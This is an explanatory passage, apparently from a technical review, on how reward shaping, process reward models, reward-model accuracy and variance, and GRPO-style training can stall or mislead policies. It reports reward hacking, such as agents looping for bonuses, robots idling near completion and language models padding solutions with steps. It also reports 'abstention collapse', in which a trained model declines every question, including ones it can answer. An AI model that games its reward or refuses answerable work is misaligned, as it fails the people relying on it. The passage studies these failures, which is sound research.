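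Any benefit must therefore come from how practical algorithms estimate the gradient. They usually judge an action by the rewards of the next few steps plus a learned estimate of what will follow, and an immediate bonus affects this judgement. Wiewiora proves a version of this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, for algorithms that store an estimated return for each action in each state. An agent that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates.

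The hint acts as a first guess at each state's value. The ideal guess is the best return obtainable from that state. When the potential equals this return, the best action has an expected reward of exactly 0, including the bonus, and every worse action has a negative expected reward, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly. But the designer would have to solve the task first to compute that potential.

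Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the guess matters. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid in which a line of lava has a single gap. It sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. They trained it with PPO under four conditions: no bonus, a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, a potential based on the length of the shortest safe path, and a bonus that rewards getting closer without penalizing moving back. Each row of the table covers ten runs, and the last column covers the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

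| Bonus | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| One-sided progress bonus | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The one-sided bonus failed in all ten runs on the lava grid and in ten more on a grid with a wall instead of lava. By the paper's calculation, stepping back and forth between two squares forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, roughly the same as reaching the goal.

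Both potentials leave the ranking of policies practically unchanged, but agents learned much faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line one. The shortest-path potential's gain over no bonus was barely significant with this view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with a 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007). The difference between the straight-line potential and no bonus could be due to chance. An agent without a bonus mostly fails because it never finds the gap. The shortest path leads through the gap, but the designer needs a map to compute it.

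The deaths in the lava are a side effect of setting the potential to zero when the episode ends. Both potentials are negative until then, so the final step earns a bonus even if it is into lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a bonus of 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for stepping towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying never becomes the best policy, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet.

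A good potential can also do harm. On the grid with a wall and a 5 × 5 view, all ten runs without a bonus learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus their potential gives even for standing still. They shifted the potential by a constant, which turns that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still never learned the task. They don't settle on a cause. Their tasks are small and they used one configuration of PPO, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings.

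### Progress scores for robots

Robot designers can now get a potential from a learned model instead of a map. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model on some 3,400 hours of video to estimate how far a task has progressed, from 0 to 1. The simple way to use it is to reward each step by the increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is almost the potential form, but the factor γ is missing, and the discounted total becomes

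−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The part in brackets rewards the robot for spending time in states with high progress. Suppose a robot holds a plug over its socket at progress 0.9. If it pushes, it has an 80% chance of inserting the plug, which raises progress to 1, and a 20% chance of dropping it out of reach, which lowers progress to 0.3. On average, pushing changes progress by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04, so holding still scores better, even though it never completes the task.

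Tan and colleagues restored the factor γ and added a reward of 1 for completing the task. On three real tasks, the robot succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 per cent without the potential form. They report that without the potential form, the robot settled in states that were merely good enough.

The contrast with a sparse reward is smaller. Across ten simulated tasks, final success was almost the same (81.0 per cent against 79.9), but the shaped reward needed 395 episodes instead of 560 to get most of the way to that level. On eight real tasks the gap was wide, 95.2 per cent against 68.0, but the two systems also used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain all of it.

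The theorem guarantees only that adding the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal under the original reward. Here the completion reward in that original reward also depends on the model, because a task counts as complete once estimated progress reaches 0.95. In a separate test, the model classified the outcome of 92.8 per cent of episodes correctly. If the robot finds a state that the model wrongly classifies as complete, potential-based shaping does not correct the error.

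### Step scores for language models

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing faces a sparse reward if only the final answer counts. A process reward model supplies hints by scoring each step of the solution. (Partial credit for the answer itself raises other problems, which belong with policy gradients.)

These hints have had mixed results in training. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the several ways it tried of dividing solutions into steps and scoring them gave a useful learning signal, on three sizes of model and two datasets. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes models that add correct but unnecessary steps to their solutions, or cut the steps to very few, without getting more answers right.

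Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the usual practice of adding up the step scores. If every sound step scores 0.9, ten steps earn 9 and twenty earn 18, even if the extra ten contribute nothing. These scores don't cancel as potential-based bonuses do, so writing more steps raises the reward just as going round the loop does. In one of their examples, a solution starts with three steps of general thinking, which score well, followed by a calculation with errors. Training on the sum makes the thinking more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, so the model learns to write thoughts about the problem without ever solving it.

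An alternative is to replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one then receives the lowest score in the solution, and later steps receive nothing. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum. In the same example, training on the minimum makes every step less likely, the first wrong one most of all. Training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps to match the results of rewarding correct final answers.

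Scoring a solution by its lowest step score can also be exploited, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to contain a bad one. Cheng and colleagues observed solutions that shrank to one step or none, and they changed how they average rewards across answers to prevent the one-step case. Their best model, which averaged 53.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, combined the step scores with a 10 per cent share of rewards for verified final answers.

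## Why do policy gradients settle on mediocre answers?

A policy gradient can stall at a mediocre answer even if the reward is exactly what the designer wants and the task is a single choice. The reason is the way most policies turn adjustable scores into probabilities. A softmax policy keeps a score θ_a, called a logit, for each action a, and chooses that action with probability

π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ exp(θ_b)

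where the sum runs over all the actions b. Language models choose each piece of text this way. A small rise in θ_a raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of the expected reward J:

∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) [r(a) − J]

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Each logit therefore changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. An action the policy rarely takes gains slowly, however good it is, even if training computes the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from trials.

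### Three options

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example with three options in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The policy starts with most of its probability on the bad option, and its average reward is 0.149.

| Option | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Speed of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
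| Bad | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The second-best option has a smaller advantage than the best, but its logit grows about 4.4 times as fast because it starts five times as probable. With a learning rate of 0.4, its probability passes 90 per cent within about 70 steps. The best option's probability first rises to about 3 per cent, because the bad option loses so much probability, and then falls to about 0.4 per cent around step 2,000. Mei and colleagues report that training takes more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best option. If the best option starts at 5 per cent and the second-best at 1 per cent, training is close to the optimum after 100 steps.

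Most of the delay comes from the bad option. The average reward in this example is

J = 0.9 + 0.1 π(best) − 0.8 π(bad)

so the second-best option, with its reward of 0.9, has a positive advantage only while the bad option keeps the average below 0.9. Once the second-best option has nearly all the probability, its logit rises at a speed of about 0.8 π(bad) − 0.1 π(best), and the best option's at about 0.1 π(best). The best option gains on it only when π(best) is more than four times π(bad). At the start it is about a hundredth of π(bad). The bad option also fades more and more slowly, because its own small probability scales its speed too. Without the bad option, and with the other two starting in the same proportion of one to five, the best option would reach 90 per cent in about 270 steps.

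For any three rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, the best option's probability is sure to keep rising once its ratio to the worst option's probability exceeds (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)). This threshold is high when the second-best option is nearly as good as the best, so the longest stalls tend to lose the least reward per step. But if the reward is a proxy, an answer that scores 0.9 on it may be worth nothing on the true objective.

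### A plateau without a peak

The policy in this example has a tiny gradient because it almost always makes the same choice, but it is not at a local optimum. As long as the logits are finite, every option has some probability, so the gradient can be zero only if every advantage is zero, which requires all the rewards to be equal. The rewards here differ, so the landscape has no critical points. Moving probability from the second-best option to the best always raises the expected reward.

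Mei and colleagues prove that training does reach the best option eventually, given exact gradients and a separate logit for each action. The remaining shortfall in reward is at most of the order of 1/(c²t) after t steps, where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in the run. Halving c therefore quadruples the time that the bound allows for. If all K options start out equally probable, the best one never falls below 1/K and the shortfall is at most 5K²/t. That is a useful guarantee for three options, but K for a language model is the number of texts it could write, and nobody would want to start it from random text. (Entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for spreading its probability, and a method called Delightful Policy Gradient are among the remedies for such stalls.)

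### When a wrong reward works better

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if a mediocre output delays training, lowering its reward can speed training up. Their setting has one prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact gradients and a vanishingly small learning rate. Each output has a fixed feature vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. In the main theorem the feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Training can then change one logit without changing the others, and the rule above applies unchanged.

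The theorem compares two training runs from the same starting point, where the possible outputs are a best one, a mediocre one and some bad ones. The first run uses the true reward. The second uses a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output the same low reward as the bad ones. If the best output starts with probability p, the first run takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to come within a set tolerance of the best true reward, while the second takes at most on the order of 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks.

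In their simulations, the true rewards are 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for three bad ones. In one run, the best output starts with probability 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.5, so the average reward is 0. The best output's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.40, so the policy shifts toward the mediocre output and stagnates. If the proxy gives the mediocre output −1 instead, the average reward drops to −0.9 and only the best output has a positive advantage. Its logit then rises at 0.095, and the policy moves directly toward it. Under the true reward, the delay was longer when the best output started with a lower probability. Gradients estimated from samples gave the same pattern.

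The theorem guarantees much less than "without limit" suggests. Ignoring constants, the two times differ by a factor of p^(−1/13), which is about 3 when p is one in a million and reaches 10 only when p is one in ten trillion. The constants weaken the guarantee further. With the rewards from the simulations and a tolerance of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum time for the slow run exceeds the guaranteed maximum for the fast run only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The actual times may differ at much larger values of p, since both bounds are loose. The theorem also assumes that the mediocre output starts with more than 88 per cent of the probability. With the rewards from the simulations, it must start with at least 92 per cent, and the best output must start with a probability below one in a million. So the evidence that a policy can get stuck from an ordinary start comes from the simulations and the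 three-option example.

The assumption of orthonormal features matters too. In a neural network, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues analyse this through the inner product between the features of the best output and those of the mediocre one:

- If it is negative, raising the mediocre output's logit pushes the best one's down. The stall gets longer, and from some starts the expected reward never exceeds the mediocre output's, although parameters exist that would make the best output almost certain. Waiting doesn't help in that case.
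- If it is positive and large enough, progress towards the mediocre output also helps the best one, and the delay largely disappears. When the two are very similar, marking the mediocre output down can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one, so the helpful error becomes a harmful one.

An almost correct proof and a polite refusal to answer could both earn a middling reward, but a policy is likely to get stuck only on the refusal. The refusal shares very little with a correct proof, whereas the almost correct proof may already contain most of its steps.

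### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis Shang and colleagues sort errors in a proxy reward by their effect on training.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can end in reward hacking |
| A bad output gets a middling score and starts out more probable than the best one | Harmful | Training can stall on it |
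| An output's score is wrong but below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | Its advantage stays negative, so it gains no probability |
| An output's score is wrong, but the policy hardly ever produces it | Benign | Its tiny probability scales its effect |
| A mediocre output gets a low score and starts out more probable than the best one | Can be beneficial | Training no longer stalls on it |

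The second row follows from the theorem by swapping the two rewards. It describes a trap in which the global optimum is still correct, because the best output has the highest proxy reward. In the third row, the average proxy reward never falls during training, so an output whose proxy reward starts below the average stays below it. The exception is an error that lowers the proxy reward of the best output itself, since the proxy reward then doesn't steer training toward it.

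The guarantee behind the fourth row limits how far the error can shift the policy, but it holds only if the wrongly rewarded output starts with a probability below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length 1 and the simulations' learning rate of 0.1, every ten further steps divide that threshold by about 22,000. If a rare bad output has the highest proxy reward, the convergence result of Mei and colleagues implies that a policy with a separate logit for each output will eventually choose it almost every time. Such an error is harmless only if training stops before the policy shifts toward that output, and a method that gets through plateaus faster makes the shift happen sooner.

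### Partial credit

Language models seldom put nearly all their probability on one exact text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why plateaus around near-certain policies matter little for these models. But a model can settle on one kind of answer while its wording stays varied. If every answer of that kind earns the same middling reward, the effect is much the same as on those plateaus.

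Partial credit creates rewards like this. Suppose an answer must meet two requirements, and at first half of the answers meet only the easy one, 1 per cent meet both and the rest meet neither. For simplicity, each group counts as a single action. If each requirement is worth 0.5, the average reward is 0.26. The logit for meeting only the easy requirement rises at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, while the logit for meeting both rises at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, about sixteen times more slowly. If only a fully correct answer gets any reward, the average is 0.01 and meeting both requirements is the only action with a positive advantage.

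Shang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, one of which was to start the response with a verb. They trained the model with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

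When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, behaved the same way.

The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, however. In the setting where it beat partial credit, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. This reward works only if the model produces fully correct answers by chance. If none of the 96 answers in a group is fully correct, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

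With some other pairs of instructions, the model learned both quickly under partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for some of these pairs but failed for others, often because the model almost never followed both instructions at first. Shang and colleagues also cite a study in which correct answers were extremely rare, and starting with partial credit before switching to all-or-nothing worked better than using all-or-nothing throughout. They chose the pairs they report to represent different behaviours, so the experiments show that each outcome can occur but not how often.

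As with the distance rewards for mazes, the designer must choose between a plateau at the start of training and a possible trap later. Which is worse depends on how often the untrained policy succeeds, which the designer can measure by sampling from it before training.

### Judging a reward model by its mistakes

For many uses of language models, no program can check whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. This measure counts all mistakes equally, although some don't harm training.

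Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answers all score below the language model's current average. Suppose that average is 0.6, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The ranking is wrong, but training discourages both answers anyway. The measure can miss serious errors, such as a low score for a preferred answer that is the best one available.

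They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting the comparisons by how likely the language model was to produce the answers did not consistently help. The predictions were much worse when they measured accuracy on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts.

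One of the 13 reward models, the small internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how much such scores can miss. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8 per cent for every language model. The table compares how training on it changed the true reward with the range for the other 12 reward models.

| Language model | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in true reward | Range for the other twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 85.4% | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
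| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.2% | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 85.0% | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 83.2% | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

The same reward model was the best of the thirteen for one language model and severely damaged two others. In a separate comparison, a GPT model judged the damaged 1B Llama model's answers better than the untrained version's less than 1 per cent of the time. Several reward models with lower harm-aware accuracy for the Llama model produced good results.

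### Accurate but flat

Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can leave training on a plateau. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy gradient depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues measure those distances by the reward variance, the average squared advantage of the answers that the current policy gives:

V = Σ π(a) [r(a) − J]²

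For a policy with a separate logit for each answer, the squared length of the gradient of the expected reward J is Σ π(a)² [r(a) − J]². Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most the reward variance, V = Σ π(a) [r(a) − J]². If V is close to zero, the gradient must be too.

This covers a case that the three-option example does not. A policy may spread its probability over thousands of answers and still be on a plateau if the reward model gives them all nearly the same score. A reward model could have perfect accuracy and still produce a tiny V if it scored all the policy's likely answers between 0.500 and 0.501, in the right order, and used the rest of the scale for answers the policy almost never gives.

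Razin and colleagues prove that when the initial variance is low, the gradient not only starts small but also cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed for any given rise in expected reward, proxy or true, is at least of the order of V^(−1/3), where V is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The result applies to general language models, not only to policies with separate logits, though it again assumes exact gradients.

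They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise the true reward quickly. It only has to score one good answer far above all the others, which it can rank in any order, as long as the policy already gives that good answer often enough. A policy that almost never gives it would receive nearly constant rewards and learn slowly, so no single reward model is best for every language model. Accuracy is enough when the reward model is instead used to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, because that choice depends only on how the answers are ranked.

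To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with several rewards on the same scale, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained the reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which ranks all the answers in the same order but gives them closer scores. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

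| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half own answers, half dataset | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across all the rewards compared, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a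 handful of rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but have low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy need not correlate negatively in other sets of rewards.

A learned reward model's early lead over the true reward does not last. With longer training on the learned model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, as the policy exploits the model's errors. High variance makes the proxy reward easier to increase, whether or not the true reward also rises. In a further experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it ranked answers too poorly for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

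## How can a training run lose its learning signal?

A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every likely answer leaves training on a plateau. A policy can also reach a plateau partway through training, even when the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Because the policy generates the samples it learns from, it can improve for a while and then start producing samples that almost all earn the same reward.

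### When every answer in a group scores the same

With GRPO, a prompt adds nothing to the reward gradient when all the answers in its group earn the same reward. The standard form of the method also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and gives eight answers per group. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. On average, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 answers, to get one group with a correct answer. If that group has exactly one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

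The signal also disappears on easy problems. At a success rate of 99 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups contain only correct answers, whereas at 50 per cent, fewer than one group in a hundred is all correct or all wrong. As a model improves, the problems it has mastered therefore stop providing a signal, and the hardest problems may never have provided one.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that this adds no signal per sampled answer. In the example, each training step gets about 13 times as much signal but also needs about 13 times as many answers.

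Another approach is to turn failed attempts into successful ones. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reads feedback such as error messages, identifies where its attempt went wrong and restarts from that point with its diagnosis as a hint. It then trains on the corrected attempt with the hint removed, so that it learns to succeed without it. The method achieved relative improvements of 5 to 52 per cent over its baselines on simulated household, shopping and science tasks and on mathematics. It also changes how training weights successes and which steps it updates, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrying.

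### Zero collapse

In some tasks the best actions lie next to a region where the reward is flat. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies this in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to the learner and a rival always bids 5. A bid of 8 earns 2 and a bid of 5.01 earns 4.99, but any bid below 5 earns nothing. While the learner is winning, training lowers its bids, because winning with a lower bid earns more. A step that is slightly too large then takes most of the bids below 5, into the flat region.

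Recovering from such a step is hard. If the bids follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy with an average bid of 6 wins about 98 per cent of auctions, and one with an average of 3 wins about three in 100,000. Each batch in the experiments has 250 bids, so the second policy would win about once in 126 batches. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, weights each action by the reward that follows it, so a batch without a win gives a gradient of exactly zero. Kumar and colleagues call this zero collapse, where the policy can still make winning bids but makes them too rarely to learn from them.

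The experiments used REINFORCE and an actor-critic method, which uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future rewards. Each episode consisted of five auctions, with a maximum total reward of 25. The policies started with an average bid of 10, well above the threshold, so that their rewards were informative from the start. With ordinary gradient steps, rewards in many runs rose and then fell to almost zero.

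One repair rescales every update to about the same length, however steep the gradient. Another replaces the ReLU at the policy's output with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth function whose slope never reaches zero. In the table, a REINFORCE run counts as successful if its average reward over the last 100 batches was at least 5, and as collapsed if it reached 5 at some point but averaged below 1 at the end.

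| Training | Successful REINFORCE runs, of 18 | Collapsed actor-critic runs, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary steps, smooth output | 15 | 0 |
| Steps of fixed length | 18 | 2 |
| Fixed length and smooth output | 17 | 5 |

The runs with ordinary steps serve as a control for both repairs and use the same starting bids and three random seeds per setting. The comparison is less exact for the fixed-length steps, because those runs lasted twice as long and each treatment had its own range of step sizes. Six of the nine actor-critic runs with a smooth output avoided collapse only because they had learned very little. In longer runs with the smooth output, all three actor-critic runs collapsed when the learning rate was ten times the one that had worked. The smooth output therefore seems to change which step sizes are safe, but not to eliminate the risk of collapse.

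The critic can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues examined one actor-critic run shortly before it collapsed, at a point with two auctions left. Bids just below the threshold were worth about 10 in future reward and bids just above it about 15, but the critic's estimates implied about 0 and −5, which reversed their ranking. The learner pays for each win immediately but receives the value of its wins only at the end of the episode. The critic estimated that future value at almost nothing, so winning looked like a pure cost. Smaller steps can't correct this because they still move the policy in the wrong direction.

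### Abstention collapse

A reward that punishes wrong answers is meant to make a language model admit when it does not know something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q)

This is positive only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

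Che and colleagues show how training on this reward can lead a model to decline everything. Suppose the model's answers are correct 95 per cent of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20 per cent of the time on the hard half. With λ = 4, answering earns an average of 0.75 on easy questions and −3 on hard ones, or −1.125 overall. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But lowering the probability of answering on all questions at once also raises the average reward, which reaches 0 when the model declines everything. Because the reward rises throughout, the collapse looks like progress on the reward curve.

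Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should limit such a drift. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let v be the logit for answering, so that the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and let v₀ be its starting value. For a single question, v changes at the rate

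σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls v back towards v₀. The factor in front of the brackets multiplies both terms and approaches zero as the model stops answering. With v₀ = 2, the model initially answers 88 per cent of the time. At v = −10, v is six times as far from v₀ as at v = 0, but the pull back is about 900 times weaker.

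If every question had its own logit, the model would keep answering easy questions because their m would stay positive. The collapse can occur only when many questions share parameters and answering every question produces a loss on average. According to Che and colleagues' analysis, measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would prevent a total collapse, because that penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

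One experiment tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, with a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything loses on average. The model had to begin each response with a marker for either answering or declining, so its exact probability of answering could be measured. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. All three random seeds gave this result.

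In a paired control, only the questions that the model usually got wrong had their reward signal removed. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient had a length of 0 and the KL gradient had a length below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the control's reward gradient had a length of 108. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. A single run of a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps. Its median then returned to 1.0, though the average probability was only 0.65.

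The mixture of questions was chosen so that answering all of them would earn a negative average reward, and both models belong to the same family. Che and colleagues note that other groups have trained models with a penalty of 1 without runaway refusal, perhaps because answering every question earned a positive average reward on their data.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a further problem once the model rarely answers, because it cancels out the size of the penalty for errors. If the model gives one wrong answer in a group of eight and declines the other seven times, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. A single correct answer gets +2.65. Errors therefore count as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold for answering drops to 50 per cent whatever the value of λ. The collapse of the 1.5B model has a different cause, since those runs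 used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation.

The repair that Che and colleagues propose makes answering compulsory in training. The model also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is

α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. The weight α must exceed 1. Without the first part, a model that is right 40 per cent of the time and reports 0.4 would earn 0.76 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports 0 would earn 1.

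On the same mixture of questions, the 1.5B model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80 per cent of questions with this reward, compared with 47 per cent with the penalty for errors. Its accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 43 per cent. The improvement held in all three seeds. However, the confidence came from a simple linear readout of the model's internal state, and the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

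### Entropy collapse

A model can also lose its learning signal while answering correctly. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Entropy collapse usually means that a policy concentrates on a few ways of answering before it has learned all it could. Once the policy's samples are nearly identical, they also receive nearly identical rewards.

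Rewarding correct answers can narrow a policy even when it has several good methods. Suppose a model uses method A 60 per cent of the time and method B 30 per cent, both always correct, and answers wrongly the other 10 per cent. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both methods have an advantage of 0.1. Under the softmax policy gradient, each method's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B. The model therefore favours A more and more, although A is no better than B, and it will seldom try B on a later problem that only B can solve.

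Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained a 7B and a 32B language model on 25,000 programming problems to study how the balance between correct and incorrect answers affects the learning signal. Ordinary GRPO gives equal total weight to the correct and incorrect answers in a group. Their variant divides the weight of the incorrect answers by a number δ. When δ is above 1, correct answers dominate and entropy collapses, because correct answers resemble one another more than incorrect ones do.

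With δ below 1, failures dominate, entropy stays high and the model learns quickly at first. But its weight changes concentrate along a single direction, and later both the reward and pass@100, the share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solves, decline. The drop in pass@100 shows that a model can lose useful variety even when its entropy is high.

Varied wrong answers raise entropy as much as varied right ones do, which helps to explain why Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and either pass@100 or learning speed. Others treat falling entropy as a warning that a run will stall. FADE, the method Decugis and colleagues themselves propose, also responds to falling entropy. When entropy drops below a target, FADE lowers δ, which gives more weight to failures. It also emphasises hard problems early in training and reduces that emphasis as the model improves.

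The two positions are compatible if entropy is a poor measure for ranking methods but useful for timing a change within one run. FADE reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the 7B model, and 2,000 steps earlier on the 32B model. Removing the adjustable δ made entropy collapse, and removing the emphasis on hard problems reduced variety. These controlled comparisons support the combination of signals more than entropy alone. A version that used entropy to steer both parts produced less varied solutions. Setting the entropy target too high also made weight changes concentrate along one direction again.

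Shi and colleagues use "entropy collapse" for the opposite drift, towards high entropy. When most attempts fail, training mainly lowers the probability of wrong answers, and without enough successes to reinforce, the freed probability spreads over everything else. Their remedy gives successes more weight by assigning the best attempts in a group a fixed advantage of 3. Under GRPO, a lone success among eight attempts already has an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes has an advantage of 1, so the boost is smallest where successes are rarest. Favouring successes need not conflict with the results on δ, since Decugis and colleagues also recommend it when the solve rate is low.

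### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Once a policy has become too narrow, raising its entropy from that point may be slow. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the collapse. They trained a 9B model to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. After the first few steps, generating the attempts for one training step took 25 minutes on average, so a stalled run wasted a lot of time.

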